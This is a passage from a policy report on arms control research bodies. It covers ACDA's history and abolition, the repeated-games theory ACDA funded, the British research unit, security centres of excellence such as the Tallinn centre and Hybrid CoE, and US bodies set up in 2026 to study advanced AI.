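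In at least one important case, the agency gave good advice that the government did not follow. During the first strategic arms talks, Smith and other ACDA officials warned against allowing missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target. President Nixon and Kissinger found the warnings annoying. The 1972 agreement limited missile launchers but not warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union then added thousands of warheads to their missiles. Krepon writes that it took another decade to begin repairing the damage. ACDA staff nevertheless defended the agreement in public and took much of the blame for its gaps.

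ACDA also trained people. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist whose father drafted the 1961 Act, commented under Krepon's article that many American arms control experts began their careers there, and Krepon agreed that the article had understated this. The value of such training is hard to measure, but it is one way to preserve expertise between crises.

### The case for abolition

In February 1995, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a paper by John Tierney, who had worked at ACDA for twelve years and thought it had outlived its purpose. The Cold War was over, and the existing treaties would take decades to carry out. The State Department's inspector general had reported in 1992 that ACDA was losing ground to other agencies and that experts disagreed on whether it still had a role. Tierney wanted to divide its work among the State, Defense and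 Energy departments.

The claim that little remained to negotiate did not hold up well. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it permanently three months later, and the comprehensive test ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996, although the United States has never ratified it. Tierney acknowledged that the inspector general had also recommended reviving the agency. Abolishing it would not have saved much money, because most of its work would have continued elsewhere.

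Tierney's better argument was that a government should not have an agency to promote one solution, because arms control is only one way to make a country safer and sometimes not the best. Reagan had put military strength first, and Tierney credited that policy with bringing the Soviet Union back to negotiations. The Spectator had made a similar argument 25 years earlier. It said that a disarmament department, unlike a defence ministry, has no forces to run, only proposals, and will be tempted to think well of them. It suggested that one office in the Pentagon had done far more for arms control than ACDA had. But it conceded that a defence ministry has an interest in its own weapons, so an opposing voice was probably useful in practice.

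That concession seems right, since nobody expected the Pentagon to give up its own preferences. But ACDA was supposed to be both an advocate and an impartial analyst, so a president had some reason to doubt that its estimate of whether a treaty was verifiable was impartial. Even Tierney wanted an independent panel, staffed by some of ACDA's own experts, to make such judgments.

### How the agency ended

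The State Department had wanted to absorb ACDA since at least 1993. According to Graham, no one else in that year's review favoured the idea. The Defense and Energy departments wanted a stronger independent agency, while the White House, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were neutral. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, the idea gained the support of Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who wanted to merge ACDA and two other agencies into the State Department.

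Helms could also block a Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which ACDA had negotiated. The United States had to ratify the convention by early 1997 to take full part in designing its inspections. In December 1996, the White House told Holum that the independent agency would have to go. Holum asked senior staff whether to "negotiate or fight", and they all chose to negotiate. By then many of the best people were leaving, as Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, told ADST. The two sides settled the terms of the merger on 18 April 1997, and the Senate approved the convention six days later.

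About 200 ACDA employees moved to the State Department on 1 April 1999, and nobody lost a job. Some had T-shirts printed showing an ocean liner called ACDA sinking into a sea called "State Department".

### What was lost

ACDA's negotiators had tried to preserve the agency's independence inside the State Department. A new Under Secretary for arms control would attend National Security Council meetings on the subject and could disagree there with the Secretary of State. The Under Secretary could also write to the president through the Secretary, who had to forward the letter but could attach comments. President Clinton confirmed the Under Secretary's right to attend the meetings in a June 1998 directive.

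These arrangements did not last. Graham says that the next administration, under George W. Bush, appointed officials who did not believe in arms control, and in 2005 it merged the separate bureaus for arms control and non-proliferation. The Under Secretary also lost the seat and access to the president. Graham mainly regrets that the change is hard to reverse. A president could ignore an independent agency, but it would still be there for the next president, as Iklé had shown by rebuilding the agency after 1973. Graham recommended that Congress either re-create the agency or write the lost rights into law.

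Rust's account is more mixed. Before the merger, officials who handled relations with particular countries did not always return ACDA's calls. Afterwards they listened, because Rust was a colleague. But at ACDA Rust had been able to comment on perhaps 15 subjects a week, and had to give up many of them after the merger. If the Secretary of State sided with a regional bureau, that decision was now final, whereas ACDA could have taken the argument to the president.

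Graham points to decisions made after the merger, including American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the rejection of inspections for biological weapons. But the Bush administration would probably have made the same decisions with ACDA in place, since it could have appointed a director who agreed with it, much as Reagan did. State Department officials also negotiated New START in 2010 without an independent agency, for a president who wanted the treaty. Independence probably matters most when the president is undecided and the State Department would otherwise settle the question alone. The 1993 testing decision is an example, but a single case is weak evidence.

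The agency's research mandate still exists in law. The U.S. Code now authorizes the Secretary of State to conduct and coordinate research on arms control policy, in almost the same words Congress used in 1961.

### The game theory ACDA paid for

In 1964 ACDA hired Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm unrelated to the software of the same name (Hart 2005, *An Interview with Robert Aumann*). The first project was about inspection, where one side looks for cheating and the other may try to hide it. A larger project on the Geneva disarmament talks started in 1965. Its members included Robert Aumann, Gerard Debreu, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who all later won the Nobel prize in economics.

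Aumann and Michael Maschler noticed that the same countries were bargaining repeatedly, and that neither superpower knew how many weapons the other had. An American proposal might therefore reveal something about the American arsenal, which the Soviet Union could use in later rounds. Richard Stearns joined them, and between 1966 and 1968 they developed a theory of when a side in this position should use what it knows. The book *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995) collects their reports.

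Their simplest model has two possible zero-sum games, A and B, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. One side knows which game they are playing, while its rival knows only that the probability of A is *p*. They play the same game for a very large number of rounds. In each round, the informed side picks a row of the payoff table and the rival simultaneously picks a column. Both then see the choices, but the rival does not see the payoff.

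Renault (2008), in a survey that shares the book's title, works through three examples of this kind. The numbers below are the informed side's payoffs, with the top row before the slash and the bottom row after it. Each game is equally likely at the start, so *p* is 1/2.

| Best policy | Game A | Game B | Payoff per round from concealing | Payoff from revealing everything | Best long-run payoff |
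|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal | 1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Reveal | −1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, −1 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal partly | 4, 0, 2 / 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, −2 / 0, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The informed side would like to play the top row in game A and the bottom row in game B. In the first round this earns 1/2 on average, because the rival has to guess which game it is. But the choice of row reveals the game, so from then on the rival picks the right-hand column in A and the left-hand column in B, and the informed side gets nothing. It does better to conceal which game it is by tossing a coin for its row in every round, in either game. This earns an average of 1/4 per round for as long as the game lasts. Over ten rounds, using the secret at once earns a total of 0.5 on average, while ignoring it earns 2.5.

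**Revealing.** The informed side can now lose but cannot gain. It avoids any loss by always playing the bottom row in game A and the top row in game B. The rival soon learns which game it is but cannot use the knowledge. To hide the information, the informed side would have to choose rows at random and lose 1/4 per round.

The informed side does better by giving an unreliable hint about which game is being played than by concealing or revealing everything. If it conceals everything, the rival plays the right-hand column, where gains in one game cancel losses in the other, and the payoff is 0. If it reveals everything, the rival plays the middle column in game A or the left-hand column in game B, and the payoff is again 0. To give the hint, the informed side chooses the top row with probability 3/4 and the bottom row with probability 1/4 in game A, and reverses these probabilities in game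 B. It then plays the chosen row for ever.

Suppose the rival sees the top row. The probability that the game is A rises from 1/2 to

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4

The rival now expects to lose at least 1 whichever column it chooses. In the middle column it loses nothing in game A and 4 in game B, for an expected loss of 1. In the right-hand column it loses 2 in A and gains 2 in B, which also gives an expected loss of 1. In the left-hand column its expected loss is 3. If the rival sees the bottom row instead, its belief falls to 1/4 and the same holds with the two games reversed. The informed side therefore gains an average of 1 per round, compared with 0 under either full secrecy or full disclosure.

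### The "cav u" theorem

One rule covers all three examples. Let *u*(*p*) be what the informed side earns per round if it reveals nothing and the rival thinks the probability of A is *p*. The informed side's long-run value is "cav *u*", the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never goes above the graph. The graph of cav *u* has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the graph of *u*.

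- In the concealing example, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is a dome. The string lies along it, so there is nothing to gain from revealing.
- In the revealing example, *u*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*), which is a bowl with both ends at 0. The string runs straight across at 0.
- In the partly revealing example, *u* is 0 when *p* is 0, 1/2 or 1, and has two peaks of height 1, at 1/4 and 3/4. The string runs flat from peak to peak, so its height at 1/2 is 1.

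The string has a practical meaning. The informed side can split the rival's belief *p* into two new beliefs, *q* and *r*, by giving hints of the right reliability. The only restriction is that the new beliefs must average out to the old one. If *q* comes about with probability *λ*, then

*λq* + (1 − *λ*)*r* = *p*

and the informed side can earn *λu*(*q*) + (1 − *λ*)*u*(*r*). The best choice of *q* and *r* gives cav *u*(*p*). In the last example, *q* is 3/4, *r* is 1/4 and *λ* is 1/2.

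The informed side cannot do better than this in the long run, because there is a limit to how much a rival can learn about one fixed fact. Renault's proof shows that the expected sum of the squared changes in the rival's belief is never more than *p*(1 − *p*), or 1/4 when *p* is 1/2. The belief must therefore almost stop moving eventually. From then on the informed side must be acting in nearly the same way in both games, so it can earn hardly more than *u* at whatever belief the rival has reached. According to Sorin's review of the 1995 book, the average extra gain in a game of *n* rounds is at most a constant divided by the square root of *n*.

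Aumann summed up the result as "you cannot use information without revealing it". A fixed end date weakens the lesson a little. In the concealing example, a side that knew the tenth round was the last could toss a coin for nine rounds and use its secret in the tenth, for a total of 2.75 instead of 2.5.

### What the theorem cannot tell a negotiator

Zero-sum games leave out the reason for arms control, which is that both sides can gain from mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game allow for such joint gains, but a zero-sum game has none, and so has no coordination failure to fix. The theorem describes how a government can get the most from a rival, and following it could be a mistake for a government that wants its rival to know the truth.

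In an assurance game, for example, a state may want to prove that it prefers restraint. With the payoffs given earlier, it gets 4 if its rival believes it and holds back, and 2 if both race. But a state that secretly has prisoner's dilemma payoffs also gets 4 if its rival believes it, because it can then race alone, and 2 if both race. Both kinds of state gain equally from claiming to prefer restraint, so the rival can't tell them apart by that claim. A signal works only if the deceitful state would not want to send it.

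Aumann and colleagues knew this, and their last report deals with games that are not zero-sum. According to Sorin, it shows that missing information, mistrust and the chance of cheating may make cooperation impossible even when it would benefit both sides. It also describes agreements that can work, which combine a plan for both sides to follow with a threat against whoever departs from it. Sometimes these are preceded by signals that neither kind of player would want to fake. Another device is a lottery that neither side can rig. Each side secretly chooses heads or tails, and they follow one plan if the choices match and another if they differ. A side that chooses at random makes the odds even, whatever the other does. Rivals could use this to decide who makes the first concession.

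These results did not show how to design a particular treaty. Game theorists took almost 20 more years to work out which agreements are possible in such games, even when only one side has a secret.

At Geneva both sides had secrets. Aumann, quoted in *Repeated Games* (2015), recalls proving that an endlessly repeated zero-sum game with secrets on both sides need not have a value. The most that one side can guarantee itself may be less than the lowest payoff its rival can hold it to, and the theory does not determine where between the two the result will fall. Roughly, each side wants to learn what it can from the other before revealing anything itself.

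The model's other assumptions also fit the 1960s poorly. It assumes the hidden fact is fixed, but both arsenals were changing every year. It also requires the two sides to agree on the starting probability *p* and to know every possible payoff, and no intelligence agency could have supplied those numbers.

### Did the research change policy?

There is no published evidence that the research affected the American position at Geneva. Aumann's account of the project describes the theory and the mathematics that grew from it but no such effect, and neither Graham's testimony nor Krepon's history of the agency mentions the research. According to the publisher's description of the book on the bookseller Blackwell's website, the work began with the problem of gradual disarmament but soon became much more general. That was good for mathematics but probably made the reports less useful to officials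 preparing for the next meeting.

Few people could have read the reports. The 1961 Act said that the results of ACDA's contract research should normally be available to the public, but Sorin could not obtain the reports in 1978 until a colleague gave him copies. Aumann and Sergiu Hart recalled that enthusiasts passed around bootleg copies.

Some influence may have gone unrecorded. The superpowers began their strategic arms talks in November 1969, a year after the last of the reports, and ACDA's director led the American delegation. An official could have learned from the reports that every offer reveals something, although experienced negotiators would have known this already. The agency's files might show whether the reports had any influence, but they are hard to search. The National Archives' *Records of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (RG 383)* explains that ACDA had no central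 filing system, so a researcher has to work out which office handled a subject.

On present evidence, the research succeeded scientifically but failed as advice. ACDA spent a tiny part of its budget on a theory that economists still use, which may well have been worth the money. But the agency influenced treaties through officials who drafted texts, argued in meetings and took part in negotiations.

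### The British research unit

Britain set up a much smaller body, the Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit, inside the Foreign Office in January 1965. It started with six staff and had four from 1968, according to Hansard (1973), the record of Parliament. It cost £88,494 in 1982–83, including salaries and accommodation (Hansard, 1983). The unit studied longer-term problems for the officials who made day-to-day policy, and it brought in people from outside the civil service. It did not lead negotiations. Its first head was Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who had written a well-known book on arms control.

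Like ACDA, the unit depended on its patrons. The Spectator reported that the unit lost momentum when Bull left and the minister for disarmament, Lord Chalfont, moved to negotiating Britain's entry into the European Community. The government was about to close the unit when President de Gaulle vetoed British membership. Chalfont returned to disarmament, and the unit survived.

The unit's work is difficult to judge because it was secret. In December 1965 the Foreign Secretary refused to give Parliament a list of its studies (Hansard, 1965). There are some signs that senior people read its studies. The government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, kept a file of comments from 1966 on a Foreign Office paper about arms control and deterrence, which the Zuckerman Archive's *CSA. Foreign Office* catalogues under the research unit.

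The unit may also have helped to start the Biological Weapons Convention. Disarmament Insight's *How arms control's past shapes its future* (2008) describes archival research by the historian Susan Wright, who found that Bull had written a secret report suggesting that biological weapons were of little use to Britain. The report set off a long argument inside the government, which ended with a British proposal to ban them. A reader who evidently knew the files replied that the whole unit had written the report, and that the report was only one of several influences on the proposal. The reader thought the main motive was to make some progress on disarmament after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that a direct link between the report and the proposal is hard to establish.

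Even a partial link would be a good return on six salaries. The unit also asked a much narrower question than Mathematica did, which was whether Britain needed a particular weapon. A minister could act on the answer without waiting for a general theory of bargaining.

The unit seems to have outlasted its American counterpart, ACDA. The National Archives' *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* catalogue says that the Foreign Office renamed the unit and later absorbed it into another department. But *Dr. John R Walker*, a biographical note from FPRI, says that Walker joined the unit in 1985 and headed it from 2014 until May 2020, more than twenty years after ACDA closed.

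## What have existing centres of excellence in security produced?

Centres of excellence usually serve several governments, whereas ACDA and the British research unit each served one. In security, the name covers quite different organisations. The table lists three examples and the Cooperative Monitoring Center in New Mexico, which does similar work under another name and brings together experts from rival states.

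| Body | Who set it up and pays for it | Who can ask it for work | Main products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence centre, Tallinn | Estonia and other sponsoring countries | Its sponsors, and NATO by request | Legal manuals, courses, exercises |
| EU centres on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | The European Union | Partner countries, which propose projects to the European Commission | Training, equipment, national plans |
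| Centre on hybrid threats, Helsinki | Finland, with fees from other EU and NATO members | Member governments, which approve its programme | Research, training, wargames |
| Cooperative Monitoring Center, New Mexico | Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory | Mainly US agencies, though it also helps foreign experts | Workshops, visiting scholarships, studies of monitoring methods |

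### How NATO accredits a centre

NATO has 30 accredited centres, on subjects from military medicine to mountain warfare. NATO's *Centres of Excellence* describes how a centre is accredited. A member country offers to host a centre. If NATO's Military Committee accepts, the host recruits other members as sponsors, and they agree on staff and money. A team from Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that plans NATO's long-term development, then visits to check that the centre has real expertise, opens its activities to every member and does not duplicate anything NATO already has. The Military Committee and the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, give final approval, and the headquarters reassesses each centre periodically.

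The centres belong to their sponsors and are outside NATO's command structure. NATO can ask a centre for help but cannot give it orders, according to C2COE, the accredited centre on command and control. NATO's requests compete with the sponsors' priorities for a place in the centre's work programme. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Centres of Excellence* (2026) explains that this arrangement gives the alliance specialist knowledge without creating new commands, and leaves the centres free to test ideas and work with universities and companies. It also costs NATO very little, since the sponsors pay.

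The drawback is that sponsors can leave on twelve months' notice or simply stop sending people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon moves to cut U.S. participation in some NATO advisory groups* (2026) reports that the United States planned to withdraw about 200 military personnel, mostly from the centres, by not replacing them when their postings ended. A former Pentagon official warned of "a bit of a brain drain".

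Accreditation is weak evidence of a centre's results, because the published criteria mostly concern its expertise and openness. A centre could meet them even if few armies followed its advice.

### The Tallinn Manual

Estonia proposed a cyber defence centre in 2004, soon after joining NATO. The idea became more urgent in spring 2007, when attackers overwhelmed the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial. The centre opened in Tallinn the following year. It runs courses and a large annual exercise in which national teams defend simulated networks. Its best-known product is the Tallinn Manual, a book on how international law applies to cyber operations.

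The 2007 attacks had raised questions that no treaty answered directly, such as when a cyberattack would justify a military response. In 2009 the centre invited about twenty lawyers and other specialists to work out how existing law applied to cyberattacks. They took three years, advised by technical experts, and several governments commented informally on drafts. The group wrote short numbered rules that every member could accept, and recorded their disagreements in a commentary. For example, they agreed that the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges was a use of force, but not on whether it was an "armed attack", which would have given Iran a right to defend itself by force.

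The first *Tallinn Manual* appeared in 2013 and dealt mainly with war. Most hostile cyber operations happen in peacetime, so a second group extended the work to subjects such as sovereignty, human rights and the law of the sea. The project's director, Michael Schmitt, said the 154 rules in the 2017 edition reflect the group's consensus (quoted in Defense Daily). Jensen's *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2018) traces that edition back to the attacks on Estonia.

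Neither edition is binding. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* states that its experts acted "solely in their personal capacity" and that the book does not represent the views of NATO, the centre or its sponsors. International law comes mainly from treaties and from what states do because they believe the law requires it. Courts may consult leading scholars to determine what the law is, but scholars cannot make it. The book's unofficial status probably made it possible, because an official NATO manual would have needed the agreement of every member government.

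But governments could not entirely ignore it. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, a Texas Law Review article, argues that if states failed to work out the rules together, projects like this one might push the law in directions they did not want. The Dutch government therefore sponsored the "Hague Process", in which officials from more than 50 states commented on drafts of the second edition.

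Some governments have since used the manual to state their own positions. Rule 4 says that a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The British Attorney General rejected the idea of such a separate prohibition in current law in 2018, while the Dutch government told its parliament in 2019 that it broadly endorsed the rule. Although the manual did not settle this disagreement, it gave both governments a precise statement to accept or reject, which helps negotiators find out sooner when they mean different things by the same word.

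There is much less evidence that the manual has restrained anyone. The lawyers Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany studied eleven cyber operations conducted after the first edition came out, and concluded in 2018 that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules. States often prefer to keep the law vague, since a clear rule against an adversary's operations would also apply to their own.

### The EU centres and their auditors

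The European Union launched its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear centres of excellence in 2010 to help countries outside the EU prepare for accidents, outbreaks and attacks. These centres are closer to a network than to research institutes. Each partner government appoints a coordinator and a team of officials. Eight regional secretariats help the governments cooperate and propose projects, and the European Commission chooses which to fund. The budget was €109 million for 2009–13 and €130 million for 2014–20.

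The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, has reviewed the scheme twice. Its first report, in December 2014, was generally positive about what the centres could achieve, according to EU Monitor's *EU's initiative for tackling safety threats (CBRN) should be carefully nurtured* (2014). The auditors made six recommendations. The most contentious was to concentrate the money where it mattered most for the EU's own security.

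The second report, the European Court of Auditors' *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018), is based on audit work from February to October 2017. The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed officials, and visited Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon. They also surveyed 61 offices and contractors, and 41 replied.

The auditors found that the EU had fully carried out three of the six recommendations and partly carried out two. It had added technical experts to the regional secretariats, for example, and involved partner countries more in designing projects. But it had not concentrated the money. The Commission accepted proposals on a first-come, first-served basis, and the regions that posed the most direct risks to the EU received only 43 percent of project funds. The number of partner countries had grown from 43 to 58 while the average annual budget had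 fallen from €22 million to €19 million, so the average annual budget per country had dropped by about a third.

The Commission objected that it could not impose priorities on a voluntary scheme, and that diseases such as Ebola can reach Europe from far away. This is a reasonable argument for working in distant countries, but it does not justify choosing projects in the order they were submitted.

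The auditors found that projects had delivered most of the training, equipment and handbooks they had promised, and that Zambia had revised its laws and created a national counter-terrorism centre. However, the scheme's objectives were so vague, and its indicators so inadequate, that the auditors could not assess whether countries had become better prepared. A third of the project evaluations were unfinished because documents were missing. The auditors nevertheless concluded that the scheme "has contributed to mitigating" the threats. That may be true, but the evidence in their report mostly shows that the activities took place.

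One of the scheme's failings was that countries waited an average of 19 months for a workshop on their needs or national plan. The Commission could have used this delay to estimate what the workshops achieved, by comparing preparedness in countries that had already had one with preparedness in countries still waiting. The comparison would have been imperfect, because the keenest countries probably applied first, but it would have been better than counting workshops.

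Some practices have changed since 2018. The auditors had asked for more exercises, and a project that began in May 2024 has run them in Cambodia, Zambia, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The EU Global Threats programme says that Cambodia reported using Southeast Asian regional procedures after one exercise, which suggests that officials applied what they had practised. The auditors had also found that every project evaluation relied on paperwork alone, whereas the European Commission's later *Evaluation of CBRN risk mitigation interventions* drew on 11 field missions to assess eight projects. But the EU has continued to extend the scheme to more countries, and PreventionWeb's *15 years of international cooperation* counts 63 partners.

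### The Helsinki centre

Hybrid threats are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, disinformation and cyberattacks, often in combination. The EU and NATO both wanted to prepare for them, but have different members and separate procedures. Nine countries, including the United States, founded the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) in Helsinki in April 2017.

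Hybrid CoE's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2017) limits membership to countries in the EU or NATO. The two organisations can send staff to board meetings, but neither is a member or has a vote. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence body, describes Hybrid CoE, which is based in Helsinki, as more independent than NATO's centres because it is a legal entity under Finnish law.

The centre depends on its member governments, which approve its budget and work programme by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A centre run this way would struggle to begin a study of whether one of its members was provoking a rival. But consensus also gives governments a reason to trust the centre, since it cannot adopt a programme that they openly oppose.

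The centre has survived the loss of its most powerful member, the United States. In January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the centre (Federal Register, 2026). By the time the United States left, the centre had 36 members, including every NATO country. Euronews Albania's *Albania is a member of Excellence's Center for Hybrid Threats* reported that Albania was the last NATO country to join. Under the founding memorandum, a departing member is asked only to try to give three months' notice.

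The other 35 countries have continued to take part. Finland covers about half of the centre's core budget of €5 million a year, and membership fees averaging about €70,000 per country supply the rest. The centre could therefore manage without almost any one member, but Finland's departure would be grounds for closing it.

The effects of the centre's work are harder to judge. Hybrid CoE reports a network of more than 3,000 practitioners and experts, and its *Hybrid threat wargaming builds resilience against the unexpected* describes regular games in which participants make decisions during a simulated crisis. Officials who have practised together may well respond faster to a real crisis, but the size of the network is not evidence that they do.

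### The Cooperative Monitoring Center

Sandia National Laboratories helps to design American nuclear weapons. It set up the Cooperative Monitoring Center in 1994 after some of its technical staff concluded that technology could help build trust between countries, according to Sandia's *Unique Sandia facility celebrates 10 years*. In cooperative monitoring, the parties to an agreement collect and share information that shows whether everyone is complying. Biringer notes in *The Role of Cooperative Monitoring in Regional Security* that this monitoring can support either a formal treaty or an informal confidence-building measure.

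The Cooperative Monitoring Center invites policy and technical experts from different countries to learn about monitoring equipment and work out how they might use it. Sandia Lab News' *Visiting Scholars Program at Cooperative Monitoring Center* describes how Nazir Kamal, a Pakistani specialist in international relations, and Pravin Sawhney, a journalist and former Indian army major, worked together in 1998 to study how their countries could be more open about their missiles. According to an editor's note, the article was finished before India tested nuclear weapons that May. Pakistan tested its own later that month.

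Other visiting scholars examined how India and Pakistan could monitor a withdrawal of forces along their border. The center's occasional paper *Cooperative Monitoring for Confidence-Building* applied the same approach to the disputed border between China and India, with proposals for the short, medium and long term.

In February 1999 India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, and they signed a formal agreement in 2005. The two countries had been giving notice of large military exercises since 1991, so the idea was hardly new to them and can't simply be credited to the center. The scholars may have helped to work out details or to persuade colleagues at home, but someone would have to trace their proposals through the two governments to find out.

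The center has at least kept its knowledge. After India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, the US Secretary of State called for "structured confidence building" between them. Within three months, Sandia National Laboratories' *Cooperative Technology Solutions for India Pakistan Leveraging Structured Confidence Building Measures* (2025) set out three scenarios, including a lasting ceasefire, and offered the center's help.

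Two rivals who examine the same sensor can learn what each would accept before either government has to commit. However, the center's work with India and Pakistan depended on a third country as host. A similar project between the United States and China would be harder to run at an American weapons laboratory, because Chinese visitors might suspect their hosts of spying and the laboratory's security officers would suspect the visitors of the same.

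### Strengths and weaknesses of the format

Centres of excellence seem best suited to slow, specialised work, such as agreeing on terms, training officials and preserving knowledge between crises. A centre with many sponsors can also survive if one government withdraws its support, provided that its host remains committed, whereas Congress and the White House could close ACDA, a national agency, on their own.

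However, most of the sponsors are allies, and their rivals cannot join. This makes sense for a centre that trains people to defend a network, but it is a serious weakness in one that studies arms races, because its analysts need to know how rivals interpret events. Rivals may also see membership as a threat. When South Korea joined the Tallinn centre in 2022, Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's Global Times newspaper, warned that a country that turned hostile to its neighbours could end up like Ukraine.

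The second Tallinn Manual partly got around this problem. Its authors included a Chinese law professor, who could take part as an individual although China could not join the centre. An alliance centre could likewise invite experts from a rival state to contribute to particular studies, without giving them classified material or a vote. The experts might not speak freely, but they could still point out where the allies had misunderstood the rival government.

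The other common weakness is that centres count their outputs more often than they measure the effects. Zambia's new law and the Dutch endorsement of Rule 4 are better evidence than a count of courses, because each is a decision by a government. A centre could collect more evidence of this kind by asking officials to record their plans before they receive its advice, then comparing those plans with what they do afterwards. Even then, it would be hard to detect the centre's greatest possible success, a rival's decision not to build something.

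## Which government bodies now study the AI race?

Several governments pay experts to study advanced AI, and two American bodies are due to report on it in early 2027. A body that studied the race itself would cover five subjects: what each competitor's AI can do, what rivals intend, whether the competitors are in a coordination failure, which coordination mechanisms might help, and how to stay in contact with rivals. No national body covers all five in its public mandate or published work, and most cover only what each competitor's AI can do.

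### The Pentagon's steering committee

In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The order, section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) and names thirteen officials as members. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's second-ranking military officer, lead the committee jointly. The other members are the deputy heads of the five armed services and the National Guard, four under secretaries, and the department's chief digital and AI officer.

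Most of the committee's work concerns the Pentagon's own use of AI. It must write a policy for adopting systems more advanced than today's and forecast which technologies could lead to AGI. It must also assess how such systems would affect commanders, and propose safeguards, including ways for people to override an AI. Its remaining tasks are to assess where adversaries' technology, operations and doctrine are heading, including any pursuit of AGI, and to develop defences against their AI.

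Congress did not assign the committee any work on mutual restraint, such as studying whether an American programme might speed up a Chinese one, what either country would accept in return for slowing down, or how anyone could verify a limit. The choice of members makes these questions less likely to come up. The four under secretaries handle purchasing, research, intelligence and money. The committee does not include the Under Secretary for Policy, whose staff deal with foreign defence ministries, or the Office of Net Assessment. The Secretary of Defense can add other parts of the department, but the State Department has no seat. A determined chair could still raise the subject, since an agreement is one way to defend against a rival's AI.

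It is not clear whether the committee has met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up on time or held a first meeting. The Pentagon does not have to announce either event, so the lack of public signs proves little. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the Secretary of Defense for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days, and suggested that it look at AI competition with China. The first firm evidence of the committee's work may be the report, which the Deputy Secretary must send to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish, except for a classified annex.

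The report could well be thin. If the committee started on time and met every three months, the legal minimum, it would have met only three or four times before the deadline. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who may write an adequate report but postpone the difficult disagreements. But they also note that similar committees have spurred the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems.

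The committee will continue until 31 December 2027, so it will have no set task for the eleven months after the report. Congress could ask it to study restraint during that time. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and destroy their weapons, is a precedent for using defence legislation to cooperate with a rival. It began as a proposed amendment to an annual defence act.

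More recently, a House amendment in June 2026 proposed a cell to analyse adversaries' AI. Drafts of the fiscal 2027 act that summer contained provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities, according to Basumallik and colleagues. It is uncertain whether the amendment will become law. If it does, the cell will add to American knowledge of what rivals can build, which other offices already study.

The 2026 act also created a separate team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). That team must brief Congress within 30 days of reaching each major milestone. The steering committee has no such duty, which is partly why so little is known about it.

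### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump's AI task force is closer to the president and has even less time. On 29 September 2026 Trump issued an order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, using the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported that the force would have 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

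The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the clock on its 120-day deadline for reporting, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The best founding date is therefore 15 October, and the report is due by 12 February 2027. It should arrive less than two weeks after the steering committee's report.

Clayton leads the force with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael also belongs to the steering committee because he is the under secretary for research. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles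 (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The force has no legal powers of its own, but its members do (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission, which Ferguson chairs, or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

At the first meeting, members divided up the work. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) gives these assignments:

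| Leader | Task |
|---|---|
| Clayton, with the National Cyber Director | Carrying out the September accord with AI companies |
| Michael | A system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems |
| Kupor | Critical infrastructure |
| Ferguson | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| David Sacks, an adviser to the president | A study of AI risks |

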